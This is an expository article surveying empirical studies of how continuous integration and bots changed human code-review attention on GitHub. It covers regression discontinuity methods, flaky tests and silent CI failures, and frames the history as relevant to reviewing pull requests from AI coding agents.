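# How Earlier Developer Automation Shifted Human Attention, and What It Predicts for the Oversight of Coding Agents

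## What did developers check by hand, and how can records show that they stopped?

Developer automation is software that takes over routine parts of software development, such as compiling code, testing it, updating its components and commenting on proposed changes. Since about 2011, teams have handed these jobs one by one to programs that run automatically whenever somebody proposes a change. Much of this happened publicly on GitHub, a website where projects store their code along with a dated log of who proposed, discussed and accepted each edit. Researchers can use that log to compare how people worked before and after a tool arrived. This history became useful in practice in 2025, when coding agents (AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps) began to submit whole changes in large numbers and teams had to decide how closely to read them.

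### One change, checked by hand

The basic unit in the log is the pull request, a proposed change to a code base that stays open for checks and comments before someone merges it. *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time* (Guo and Leitner, 2019) describes the usual process. A contributor copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request against the original. In one or more rounds of code review, other developers read the change and ask for corrections. Then someone with permission to alter the main version approves the change and merges it, and users get it with the next release.

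Suppose a calendar program shows meetings an hour late in summer, and a volunteer sends a fifteen-line fix that also adds an outside library for time zones. On a team without automation, the maintainer who picks it up has a lot to do before she thinks about time zones. She downloads the change, combines it with the current main version and looks for conflicts with other people's edits. She checks that the result compiles. Then she runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right outputs for known inputs. If the volunteer wrote no test for the summer case, she asks for one.

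Then she reads the code for style, logic and design. Style covers names, layout and the project's conventions. For logic, she might check whether the fifteen lines also work in Chile, where summer comes in December. For design, she might ask whether the program would need this fix if it stored all times in one standard zone. She has to check the library separately, finding out who maintains it, whether its licence permits the use, whether the chosen version has known security holes and which other libraries it depends on. After the merge, somebody still has to watch for new versions of the library.

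A machine can compile code and run tests because the result is a yes or a no, whereas design takes judgement and knowledge of the project. The line between the two kinds of work has never been sharp. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2017) describes automated builds as covering unit tests and clean merging, while human reviewers look for breaches of coding standards and simple logic errors. Machines have since taken over some of the reviewers' checks too.

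Review also has purposes besides catching mistakes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, list passing on knowledge, training newcomers, keeping the team aware of its own code and controlling what enters it. The mechanical checks served these purposes by accident, because a maintainer who had to download and run a change by hand had at least opened it.

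### The tools, in order of arrival

Continuous integration, or CI, came first. A CI service builds the software and runs its tests on every proposed change. Each run is called a build, and it passes or fails. CI took over compiling the software, running the tests and checking that changes merge cleanly. Some teams built their software every night by 1997, as *Continuous integration in a social-coding world* (2015) recounts, and developers often credit the idea to a 2000 blog entry by the programmer Martin Fowler. Travis CI, a hosted service that started in 2011, made CI easy for volunteer projects. *An Analysis of 35+ Million Jobs of Travis CI* (2019) covers 272,917 projects that had used it. In 2019, GitHub added CI to its own automation service, GitHub Actions. The paper *GitHub Actions* found the service in 1,489 of 5,000 active repositories, or about 30 percent, while an earlier study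 had found it in 0.7 percent of the repositories it examined.

Dependency bots followed in the mid-2010s. These programs open pull requests to update the outside libraries a project uses, so they took over watching for new versions. Dependabot, the best known, dates from 2017, and GitHub bought it in 2019. *When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) sampled projects that adopted their first bot between 2016 and 2025, most commonly in 2020. The sample capped each bot's share at 40 percent, and Dependabot reached that cap with 1,200 projects. A person still had to decide whether to accept an update, unless the team switched on auto-merge, which merges a pull request without a human decision once it meets set conditions, usually passing tests.

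Code-review bots, which comment on proposed changes, spread at about the same time. The early ones were simple. Codecov reports test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) dates its first comments to April 2016 in the web framework CakePHP and July 2016 in the programming language Julia. Other bots, such as the Review Bot that *Suggestion Bot* (2023) describes, gather warnings from programs that search code for errors without running it. These tools took over reminding developers to add tests and much of the work of checking style. Golzadeh (2023) lists bots that report CI failures, check licence agreements, sort incoming issues, review code and update libraries. From about 2023, bots built on language models also began to comment on logic, which until then had needed a human reader.

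Coding agents began writing pull requests regularly in 2025. Agarwal and colleagues cite a count of more than 400,000 from OpenAI's Codex alone in the two months after its release. An agent writes the change, and it can also run the tests and answer reviewers' comments. The developer who gave it the task is its invoker. CI and coverage bots had checked code that a person wrote and usually understood. When an agent writes the fix to the calendar, the invoker may be the first person to read the fifteen lines, and if the invoker only skims them, there may be no one else who reads them.

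### Attention and its traces

GitHub records comments, approvals, requests for changes and the time of each, but these don't show whether a reviewer studied the code for an hour or approved it without reading it. Studies of attention therefore have to infer it from recorded actions, and each kind of record misses something different.

| Trace | Usual reading | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per pull request | Effort that people put into discussing a change | Silent reading; talk by email, chat or in person |
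| Number of human reviewers | How many people looked | People who read and left no mark; people who approved without reading |
| Requests for changes | A reviewer found something to correct | Objections in ordinary comments; faults the author fixed earlier because a build failed |
| Time to merge | How long the change was under scrutiny | Hours in a queue when nobody was reading |
| Share of pull requests merged | How strict the reviewers were | A change in the quality of what contributors send |

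Comment counts are the most heavily used measure, and they need the most care. Wilson (2021), in *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects*, points out that the number of comments depends on how long a pull request stays open, so anything that speeds up merging will lower the count even if people behave as before. Wessel and colleagues control for time to close in their model of comments. They also remove bot comments before counting. Otherwise, a pull request with a coverage report, a build summary, a licence notice and one human comment would count as a discussion of four comments. This filtering is imperfect because some accounts are shared by a person and a bot.

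Elapsed time is also an unreliable measure of review effort, because it can include time when nobody is reviewing. A developer quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said, "we do not even start reviews before CI is green." In such a team, the elapsed time includes the wait for CI, while reviewers do other work. The time until a change reaches users is an even worse measure. Guo and Leitner found that it depended mainly on the release calendar, since a change merged just after a release has to wait for the next one. Counts of merged pull requests also contain errors, because some merged pull requests appear on GitHub as rejected.

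These faults bias the comment count in different directions. A falling count exaggerates the loss of attention when people have moved their discussions to chat or read without commenting, but machine comments counted by mistake hide that loss.

### Coverage, depth and independence

"Less review" can mean three different things, and the later evidence makes sense only if they are distinguished. Review coverage is the share of merged changes that at least one human reviewed. Review depth is how closely someone examined a reviewed change, which researchers usually approximate by counting comments or requests for changes. Independent review is review by a person who neither wrote the change nor invoked the agent that wrote it.

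In a hypothetical project that merges 100 agent-written pull requests in a month, someone other than the person who invoked the agent reviews 45, the invoker alone reviews 40, and nobody reviews 15. Coverage is 85 percent, but independent review is only 45 percent. If reviewers approved 70 of the 85 without comment, review depth may be low, although silent approvals cannot prove it. If 60 percent of the human-written changes in the same project get an independent reviewer, the agents' changes get independent review less often. An analyst who counts the invoker as an ordinary reviewer would compare 85 percent with 60 percent and conclude the opposite.

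Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' pull requests got more or less independent review than people's depended on how the researchers classed the invoker. The distinction between review coverage and depth matters just as much. In the same sample, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell between mid-2025 and early 2026, while another study they cite reports that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. These findings are compatible because a team can review more of its changes but examine each one less closely.

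Researchers call the second pattern habituation, meaning that people scrutinise cases less closely as they see more similar ones. Habituation need not be a mistake. Automation complacency is a stronger claim, that someone checks a machine less closely than its error rate warrants. To show complacency, a researcher needs the machine's error rate as well as evidence of how closely people checked its work, and most repository studies have only the latter.

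### Regression discontinuity design

To judge whether a tool contributed to a fall in comments after a team adopted it, many studies use regression discontinuity design, a statistical method that looks for a jump or a change of slope in a trend at the moment of adoption. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) lists fourteen such studies of software projects. Public health researchers use a closely related method called interrupted time series, which *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends for interventions that begin on a clearly defined date.

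The researcher lines up many projects on their adoption dates, typically with twelve months on either side, and often leaves out the thirty days around adoption as too unsettled. The model, in the form Wessel and colleagues give it, is

y = α + β·time + γ·intervention + δ·time after intervention + η·controls + ε

- **y** is the trace in a given month, for instance the comments on a typical pull request.
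- **α** is the baseline, the value from which the other terms add or subtract.
- **β·time** is the trend that was already under way. Time counts the months from the start of the observation period, and β is the change per month before adoption.
- **γ·intervention** is the jump. Intervention is 0 before adoption and 1 after it, so γ is the sudden rise or fall at the switch.
- **δ·time after intervention** is the change of slope. This count stays at 0 until adoption and then runs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The slope is β before adoption and β + δ afterwards.
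- **η·controls** stands for other measured influences on y, such as the project's age, the number of its contributors and the number of pull requests it receives, each with its own coefficient. **ε** is whatever remains unexplained.

A hypothetical team's pull requests averaged 4.0 comments before it adopted a tool, with no trend, so β is 0. The model gives γ = −0.5 and δ = −0.05, which means that the average fell by 0.5 comments at adoption and then by another 0.05 each month. With the controls held constant, the model predicts 4.0 − 0.5 − (6 × 0.05) = 3.2 comments per pull request after six months and 2.9 after a year.

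This regression is better than comparing averages because it includes a term for the earlier trend. If a second team's comments had been falling by 0.05 a month for years and kept falling at the same rate after adoption, the average for the twelve months after the switch would be 0.6 comments lower than for the twelve months before. A careless analyst would attribute that drop to the tool. In the regression, the earlier trend would account for the whole drop, so γ and δ would both be zero.

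Published models are somewhat more elaborate. Wessel and colleagues use the median for each month, because a few very long discussions would distort the mean, and they give each project and programming language its own baseline. They also put comments on a logarithmic scale, so a δ of −0.05 would mean roughly 5 percent fewer comments with each month, rather than 0.05 fewer comments.

The equation doesn't identify which comments went missing. If the first team lost 0.8 comments per pull request because nobody had to type "please add a test" any more, its reviewers may be reading as carefully as ever, but if the lost comments were questions about time zones, they may be reading less carefully. Some researchers interview developers or read the comments to find out.

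### What a break at adoption cannot settle

The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell devised the regression discontinuity design in 1960 to study awards given to pupils who scored above a certain mark on a test. Pupils one point below the mark closely resemble those one point above it, and neither group could choose which side to fall on. A software team, however, chooses when to adopt CI. It may do so in the same month as it rewrites its contribution rules, recruits two maintainers and clears out old code, and any of these changes could also affect the number of comments. According to Cassee and Feldt, an early study of CI excluded the month around adoption because its researchers had seen projects restructuring their build systems and dependencies then. Excluding that month removes the temporary disruption from the comparison, but not the lasting effects of those other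 changes.

Teams may also adopt a tool when their problems are at their worst. Shi and Gong found that conflicts between contributors rose in the months before a project's first bot arrived and fell afterwards. The bot may have reduced the conflicts, or they may equally have been at a peak that would have passed anyway. Shi and Gong could not rule out the second explanation because they had no comparison group of projects that adopted no bot. Project age may also distort such results. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) cites a causal analysis by Neto and colleagues in which project age confounded the apparent gains in quality from CI.

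Such comparison groups are rare, but Guo and Leitner built one from 28 projects that had apparently never used CI, giving each a mock adoption date 38 percent of the way through its life. A plain before-and-after test found a significant shift in time to merge in 89.3 percent of these projects, even though they had not adopted CI, compared with 78.2 percent of the projects that had. The number of pull requests per release, however, grew only among the real adopters. When they fitted regression discontinuity lines to single projects, neither the straight nor the curved versions ever explained more than about a third of the variation. Researchers can use the method to learn something about the average of hundreds of teams, but very little about any one team.

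Researchers often have to guess when a project adopted a tool. Wessel and colleagues use the date of the first bot comment because GitHub does not supply the installation date. *On the Need to Monitor Continuous Integration Practices* (2024) reports that CI studies without a precise criterion have most often counted signing up for a service as adoption. But *Continuous integration in a social-coding world* found that although most of its sampled projects had configured a CI service, fewer than half used it. Researchers also commonly drop projects that later switched a bot off. This is sensible for measuring the bot's effects, but it biases the sample by removing teams that found the bot useless or annoying.

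A tool can also change the mix of pull requests. If 40 human pull requests get four comments each, and a dependency bot adds 40 routine updates that nobody discusses, the average falls from four comments to two, even though reviewers treat their colleagues' work exactly as before. The method also can't detect a loss of attention spread over several years, because it looks for a break in the data and a gradual decline doesn't produce one.

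Even with the same data, results can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Cassee and Feldt reran a study of CI and code review that Cassee had co-written in 3,072 ways, varying nine decisions that could reasonably have been made differently. Only six versions reproduced the published results in full, though this was a strict test that required the same direction and significance for three coefficients in each of four models. In about a third of the versions, at least one claim was no longer supported. In another third, at least one result pointed the other way or appeared where the original had found none, and in the rest at least one model could not be fitted. The length of the time periods mattered most, and all six full matches used periods of 45 days where the original had used 30. For the two measures of comments, about a fifth of the versions matched the original and few contradicted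 it, while results for how much code authors rewrote during review often reversed. Findings that reviewers commented less after adopting CI therefore deserve more trust than findings about how the code changed during review.

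## What did reviewers stop doing once continuous integration ran the tests?

CI was supposed to improve review as well as save work. A maintainer who no longer has to download the calendar fix, compile it and run its tests could use the time to ask whether the fifteen lines work in Chile, or whether the program should store times differently. Daniel Ståhl and Jan Bosch argued in 2014, based on a survey that Guo and Leitner cite, that automating builds and tests saves programmers' time for more creative work. Five years later, this was still a conjecture for review. In a thesis on how often reviewers discuss design, ElZanaty (2019) wrote that automated checks had "hypothetically" freed them for higher-level issues.

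### Less discussion, but no fewer updates

*The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) tested the expectation on 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI. Cassee later reran this regression discontinuity study with Feldt. The researchers separately counted general comments, which appear in the main conversation under a pull request, and review comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code. They also measured how much pull request authors changed the code during review, including changes prompted by review comments.

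After CI arrived, people discussed pull requests less. Fewer rounds of correction don't account for the decline, because the number of edits developers made after opening a pull request did not fall enough to explain it. Cassee and colleagues concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication, and called CI a "silent helper". *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (Khatami and Zaidman, 2023) put the reduction at an average of one review comment per pull request.

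That average comes from projects with a lot of discussion, because the researchers' published scripts, *code_reviews*, collect data only from projects with more than 1,000 general comments on their pull requests. A small project whose maintainer merges most pull requests without comment may have had no comments to lose. The finding that communication fell is firmer than the finding that the amount of work stayed the same, judging by Cassee and Feldt's rerun.

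A later study with nearly the same design got a different result. *GitHub Actions* followed 662 projects for a year before and a year after they adopted GitHub's own automation service. On pull requests that the team eventually merged, comments dropped by about 2 percent at adoption and then rose by about 0.6 percent a month, ending the year roughly 5 percent above the earlier trend. On rejected pull requests, comments rose by about 3 percent at first and then declined, ending the year roughly 17 percent below the earlier trend. The pattern was similar among the projects that used the service for CI.

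The results most likely differ because many of these teams already had CI. The sample came from GitHub's most popular projects, and Hilton and colleagues had found CI in 70 percent of such projects by 2016. If a team moved its tests from Travis CI to GitHub Actions, the comments that CI makes unnecessary would have disappeared years earlier. The later result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, but the drop of one comment applies to a team's first CI service and can't be assumed for every new piece of automation.

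### What the missing comment might have been

Suppose a team's pull requests each drew four comments and four updates before CI, and three comments and four updates afterwards. Perhaps one of the four earlier comments said that the tests failed on the reviewer's machine. With CI, the author learns this from the failed build and fixes it before anybody looks. The reviewer then has one fewer problem to report and makes the same three comments about logic as before.

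But perhaps developers had always run the tests themselves, and all four of the old comments were about logic. Reviewers may now read faster because they see that the build has passed, and raise three points instead of four. The fourth update would then be a repair to a build that failed because of a setting in the CI service, and reviewers would have looked at less of the code than before.

GitHub's log would contain the same numbers for both teams. Even the number of updates prompted by reviewers' comments would fall from four to three for both. To judge which account is more plausible, researchers can look at how reviewers respond to build results, what happens to software quality, and how many pull requests the same people have to handle.

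### Why projects that build often also comment more

Rahman and Roy examined about 578,000 builds of pull requests and concluded that passed builds encourage people to take part in review, which seems at first to contradict the fall in discussion. The quarter of projects with the most builds per month averaged 1.50 comments per build, against 0.84 in the quarter with the fewest. The gap was proportionally wider for comments on particular lines (0.52 against 0.24) than for general ones (0.99 against 0.60). Over 48 months, comments stayed at a steady rate in five of the projects that built most often, but not in five of those that built least often.

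The conclusion about passed builds is weaker than it sounds. Passed builds accounted for most of the review activity largely because 69 percent of the builds in the sample passed. Calculated from the paper's counts, the share of builds that came with review comments was about 41 percent for both passed and failed builds. The dataset also pairs each build with the comments posted since the previous build, so those comments came before the build's result.

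Rahman and Roy dealt with this second problem by checking whether the comment figures for a pull request changed after a build. The figures changed in 8,870 of 31,648 pull requests. The preceding build had passed in 64 percent of these cases, slightly below the pass rate for all builds. A higher share would not prove much either, because teams that wait for a build to pass before reviewing will comment after passed builds however carefully they read.

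The difference between frequent and rare builders is larger, but it doesn't show what changed when projects adopted CI, because all of these projects had it. Rahman and Roy compared projects with each other, while Cassee and colleagues compared each project with its own past, so the two studies can find opposite patterns and both be right. Suppose a large project averaged five comments per pull request before CI and four after, while a small one went from two to one. If the large project also runs many more builds, comparing the two after adoption will show more comments where there are more builds, even though comments fell in both projects when CI arrived.

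A bigger team, or a company that pays its reviewers, could easily produce both more builds and more comments. Khatami and Zaidman measured how intensively 1,454 Java projects used testing, code review, CI and automatic code analysis. They found only weak correlations between some of these practices, so there is little reason to think that builds and comments rise together as a rule. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence of what reviewers stopped doing.

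### How reviewers use the build result

Reviewers evidently take build results into account. Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues (2019) studied how developers in 69 projects used these results when discussing pull requests, in *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration*. According to the summary in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, a successful build made a merge about 1.5 times as likely. The same paper reports that Yu and colleagues found that breaking the build made rejection 89.6 percent more likely.

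Zampetti and colleagues found that teams sometimes merged a pull request even though its build had failed, for instance when the failure came from minor warnings about the code. When a build failed, the pull request's age, its size and the comments on it were more strongly associated with the outcome. Somebody had to work out whether the failure mattered. Reviewers didn't have this job before CI, and it is tedious when tests fail at random.

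A passed build requires no such investigation, so a reviewer could become careless here. If nobody wrote a test for summer time in the southern hemisphere, the calendar fix passes, and the reviewer has to notice the missing case unaided. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* reports a survey with 450 responses from 73 projects, in which developers most often mentioned automation and confidence as the effects of CI on review. Confidence is reasonable if the tests are good, but a reviewer who had stopped reading closely would also report it, so it fits both accounts of the missing comment.

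Evidence on software quality gives some support to the explanation that reviewers said less because less needed saying. Vasilescu and Yu studied 246 GitHub projects in 2015 and found that teams with CI integrated more contributions from outsiders without any observable loss of code quality. Core developers, the people with lasting responsibility for a project, also discovered significantly more bugs. If reviewers had stopped making checks that mattered, and nothing had replaced them, more defects should have got through.

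It doesn't rule out the other account, because the new tests may have caught as many defects as less attentive reviewers missed. Machine checking would then have replaced some human checking without a visible rise in defects. The increase in bugs that core developers found is also hard to interpret, since people find more bugs both when they search better and when there are more to find. Defects are also a poor measure of design, because a program that stores times in three different formats can work for years before it becomes difficult to change.

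### More pull requests, and no quicker merging

Most projects did not merge changes sooner after adopting CI, though they might have if CI had simply removed work from each review. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues compared 162,653 pull requests from 87 projects before and after the adoption of Travis CI. In 73 percent of the projects, pull requests were merged faster before adoption. Merged changes reached users sooner after adoption in only 51.3 percent.

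CI probably did not cause the slower merges that Bernardo and colleagues observed. In Guo and Leitner's replication, which added a comparison group of projects without CI, merging became faster after adoption in 29.4 percent of the original projects and 19.5 percent of a new set of 54 adopters, compared with 28 percent of the projects without CI. Merging seldom sped up as projects grew older, whether or not they used CI.

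Only the adopters handled more pull requests per release after CI arrived. They released as often as before, so they were getting through more changes in the same time. Zhao and colleagues also followed projects across the adoption of Travis CI, but they found no change in the trend of how many pull requests teams closed. Vasilescu and Yu's result on outside contributions, however, is consistent with Guo and Leitner's.

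Comments per pull request can fall even as reviewers write more comments in total, if the number of pull requests rises. Suppose a team used to handle 20 pull requests per release with four comments on each, and now handles 40 with three comments on each. Its reviewers write 120 comments instead of 80, but each change gets less discussion. They have spent all the time CI saved on reviewing more changes rather than examining each one more closely, so the fall doesn't mean they have become lazy or complacent.

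It is unclear how common such teams are. Bernardo and colleagues suggested that the larger number of submissions might explain slower delivery, but also concluded that CI helps projects decide on pull requests without overloading reviewers. Still, handling more submissions is the best-documented use of whatever time CI freed, because the comparison group makes it harder to attribute the increase to projects getting older.

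### Which topics left the discussion, and did design gain?

None of these studies sorted reviewers' comments by topic before and after a project adopted CI. They therefore don't show that attention moved to design, and the topics reviewers stopped raising can only be inferred from what CI does. The likely ones are that a change doesn't compile, conflicts with the main version or fails the existing tests. An author now gets this information from the build, usually before a reviewer looks at the change.

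Reviewers are less likely to have stopped commenting on style at this stage. A CI service can run style checks, but only if the team sets them up, and many teams didn't. Khatami and Zaidman cite an analysis of 119 Java projects by Vassallo and colleagues, in which only 11 percent of builds included continuous checks of code quality. They also cite Beller and colleagues, who found about three review comments on maintainability (how easy the code is to read and change) for every one on whether the code worked correctly. Tests address correctness, so a CI service that only compiled the code and ran the tests didn't cover most of what reviewers traditionally commented on.

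Comments can be counted by topic, as a study of a different kind of automation shows. In *Between JIRA and GitHub*, Moharil, Orlov and colleagues (2022) examined a bot in nine projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large host of open-source software. The bot posted a note in a project's issue tracker, where people report bugs and request features, whenever somebody opened or merged a related pull request. Before the bot, developers had to remember to post these notes by hand.

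The researchers used keywords to identify human comments that mentioned pull requests and fixes. These comments fell immediately when the bot arrived, as one would expect if it had taken over writing them, but then began to increase at a rate that would cancel the initial drop in about seven months. The total number of human comments showed no significant change at any point. Nine projects are a small sample, and writing a note about a merge is a much smaller job than running tests. But even this shift could not have been seen from the total alone, which is a reason not to guess at topics from the totals in the CI studies.

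Most studies of design discussion in code review have covered only a single period. ElZanaty classified 2,817 comments from 220 reviews in two parts of OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform, to measure how often reviewers discussed design and what kinds of design question they raised. Both parts already had automated checks, so the study could not establish whether reviewers had discussed design less before the checks were introduced.

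*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study of changes that noticeably affected a program's architecture (how its main parts fit together). Only 31 percent of the reviews of these changes contained any written discussion of that effect, even though it was an important question that reviewers with time to spare could have raised. The share may have been even lower before automation, and some reviewers may have considered the architecture and seen no problem. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers generally turn to design once machines handle the routine checks.

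The nearest thing to support for that idea comes from developers' own accounts. Panichella and Zaugg (2020) analysed 648 review comments from ten open-source projects and surveyed 52 developers. They concluded that newer practices such as continuous delivery, in which software keeps every accepted change ready for release, had led developers to do more things during review and expect more kinds of feedback. Review had therefore gained tasks as well as lost them, but some of the new tasks came from the automation itself.

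## Which failures came with continuous integration, and how did teams respond?

A maintainer who runs the tests by hand can see how many there are and what they print. With CI, she sees a green tick or a red cross next to the pull request and may never look at the tests or their output. That saves time as long as the marks are reliable, but a change can get a tick because the tests barely touched it, or a cross because a test failed by chance. The CI service also needs access keys and outside components, which gave attackers a new target.

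### Passed builds that checked little

Practitioners call it "continuous integration theater" when a team runs a CI service but skips the practices that make it useful. Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration Theater*, looked for signs of it in 1,270 projects that used Travis CI between 2012 and 2016. One sign was low test coverage. In the 51 projects with data, coverage averaged 78 percent, with Java projects at 63 percent and Ruby projects at 86 percent. One Java project had only 4 percent coverage, so its builds could pass without the tests running about 96 percent of its lines.

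The average coverage is probably higher than in projects generally, because all 51 had signed up with a service that tracks coverage, and a team that neglects its tests has little reason to do that. The lowest figure is also questionable, because a single commit that excluded some directories later raised that project's coverage from 4 to 29 percent.

High test coverage doesn't guarantee much either, because a test could run all fifteen lines of the calendar fix with a July date in Berlin and never try a date in Chile. A team that relies on its tests to catch faulty library updates has the same problem.

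A CI service can report a pass when a check has failed or never ran. Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Illusion of Success*, examined 92 public reports of jobs (the separate tasks that make up a build) that appeared to succeed but had failed at least partly. Problems with saving or passing on files accounted for 28 percent, and faulty caches for 23 percent. Scripts that ignored exit codes, the numbers programs return to show whether they succeeded, accounted for 18 percent. Engineers at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS described test jobs that silently skipped buggy files because of caching.

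To estimate how often successful jobs hide failures, Aïdasso and colleagues counted reruns of such jobs in 81 TELUS projects. Developers had rerun 11 percent of the jobs, and over a third of the reruns came more than 24 hours later, as expected if someone had noticed a missing file the next day. But a rerun is weak evidence of a hidden failure. In *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*, Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) found that 17 percent of the builds developers restarted had already passed. Nearly all of these passed again, and the researchers could not work out why anyone had restarted them.

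Teams also ignore failures on purpose, for instance by marking a job as allowed to fail so that the build passes anyway. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) cites earlier work that found actively ignored failures in about 12 percent of builds. Ignoring failures is reasonable for an experimental job, but somebody has to remember the exception.

Even a strict release gate can let software through without running all its checks. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate that a company's software had to pass before release. The gate reported a pass although one group had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of its eight. It recorded only passes and violations, so a check that never ran did not count as a violation. Jeon added a third result, "unable to determine", which made the gate fail when checks were missing. One case can't show how common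 the fault is, but other teams could adopt the fix with little work.

### Builds that stayed broken

Felidré and colleagues also found that 85 percent of the projects had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days. This is less alarming than it sounds, because there was no agreed limit and the researchers set the threshold at the third quartile of their own sample, so about a quarter of all broken builds lasted that long or longer. If every broken build carries a one-in-four risk, a project with ten broken builds has a 94 percent chance of at least one long one. The differences between projects are more informative. Large projects took one or two days on average to repair a build, while very small ones took about three weeks, perhaps because many of them depend on one person.

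*Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, gives a better idea of how long failures last. It followed 30.9 million runs of workflows, GitHub's name for automated processes such as a build, in 43,936 repositories from February to September 2026. It left out runs on pull requests, so its results concern the main version of each project. One run in ten failed, and three-quarters of those failures came straight after another failure of the same workflow.

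Most failures were brief, and two-thirds of failing streaks had ended by the next run. But the 19.5 percent of streaks that lasted more than a day accounted for 91.7 percent of the time workflows spent failing. Six percent of workflows failed every time they ran. Some workflows only label bug reports or publish documentation, so a long failure isn't always dangerous.

*Beyond the YAML File* (2026) examined how teams responded to failures in a small sample of 21 repositories. In 76 percent of the repositories with failures, the team fixed some of them within minutes or hours. Teams left other failures for days or months, or never dealt with them. One maintainer took almost two months to fix a failure caused by a library update.

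When a scheduled workflow (one that runs at set times) had been failing for over a week, developers were still changing the code in 74 percent of cases, so abandoned projects don't explain most of the long failures. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues point out that the developers may not have known about the failure. GitHub notifies only the person who last edited the schedule, and only if that person has asked for such notices. Before CI, the maintainer who ran the tests also saw them fail.

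A build that is already failing does little to warn developers about new problems. If the calendar program's build has shown a red cross since March because of an expired access key, it will show the same red cross when someone introduces a bug in June. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues cite a study of 27 projects by Shirakawa and colleagues, in which tests that kept failing across several commits made up 43 percent of all test failures. Only four projects had such tests, so a few teams produced nearly half the failures by not fixing them.

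It is harder to show that neglected builds let more bugs through. *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (Santos, da Costa and Kulesza, 2022) found that poor build health, meaning failures on many days, was associated with more bug reports in 90 projects. Neglect could explain this association, but so could buggy code, since it also breaks builds.

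### False alarms and the rerun button

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next, even though the code is the same. The cause may be a slow network, or two parts of a program that don't always finish in the same order. If a build runs 100 tests and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of failing wrongly, about 39 percent of builds will have at least one false failure.

Suppose the calendar project has tests like this, and the build for the summer-time fix fails. The maintainer spends twenty minutes reading the log, finds that a test of email reminders timed out, and reruns the build, which passes. The same thing happens the next week. The third time, she presses the rerun button before opening the log, because rerunning takes almost no effort and has worked twice.

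Rerunning a failed test without reading the log is sensible when most failures are false alarms. A bug that breaks the test every time will break it again, and the developer will read the log then. But a bug that breaks the test only half the time has an even chance of passing the rerun, and if she reruns the test up to three times, it will get through in seven cases out of eight. Such bugs are often serious and hard to reproduce, and the log she skipped may have been the best evidence of one.

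Google's figures show why the habit can seem reasonable. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5 percent of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16 percent of the company's tests had some flakiness. Yet *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites a Google figure that flaky tests were involved in 84 percent of changes from pass to fail, which are the failures a developer has to deal with. In a later post, Google counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a single week, under 2 percent of its tests. This share is probably lower because a test that gives a flaky result twice a year will seldom do so in any given week.

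Developers' own accounts fit this explanation. *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022), based on 170 survey responses, found that developers who met flaky tests more often may be more likely to ignore potentially genuine failures. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) reports that developers lose trust in flaky tests and disregard their results. Neither finding shows how many real bugs people missed as a result.

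Durieux and colleagues monitored Travis CI for about ten weeks in late 2019 and recorded 3.3 million builds, of which developers restarted at least 1.72 percent. Of the restarted builds, 46.77 percent went from failing to passing. Developers made 42 percent of the restarts within half an hour. Test failures were the most common reason for the original failure, and about 55 percent of those builds passed after a restart, compared with 78 percent of builds that had failed while installing libraries. Developers seem to find it harder to recognise false alarms from tests.

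By the paper's counts, developers restarted fewer than 5 percent of failed builds, and most projects with any restarted builds had only one. But in the error-tracking project Sentry, developers restarted 14 percent of all builds. Pull requests with a restarted build took a median of 48 hours to merge, compared with a median of 16 hours across projects that restarted builds at least occasionally. The restarts can't account for all of that delay, because a difficult change is likely to need both more reruns and more discussion.

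Researchers have since counted reruns on GitHub Actions and in OpenStack, where developers request one by typing "recheck". Their studies include *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023), *Rechecking Recheck Requests in Continuous Integration* (Brus, Maipradit and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026).

| Study | Builds | How often people reran | Result of the rerun |
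|---|---|---|---|
| Durieux and colleagues | Travis CI, late 2019 | 1.7% of builds | 47% went from failing to passing |
| Ge and Zhang | 1,960 Java projects on GitHub Actions, 2023–24 | About 1.1% of builds | 68% had a job that both failed and passed |
| *Repeated Builds During Code Review* | 66,932 OpenStack reviews | After a failure in 55% of reviews | 42% changed the failing result |
| Brus and colleagues | OpenStack, 2014–24 | 353,700 rechecks after failures | 33% succeeded |

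OpenStack's rerun figure looks much higher partly because it counts reviews, and one review can involve many builds. Ge and Zhang's raw figure was 3.2 percent, but about two-thirds of those reruns happened only because a maintainer had to approve a newcomer's build before it could start. Excluding those reruns, the rate on GitHub Actions is close to the earlier Travis CI rate, although the samples differ too much to establish a trend.

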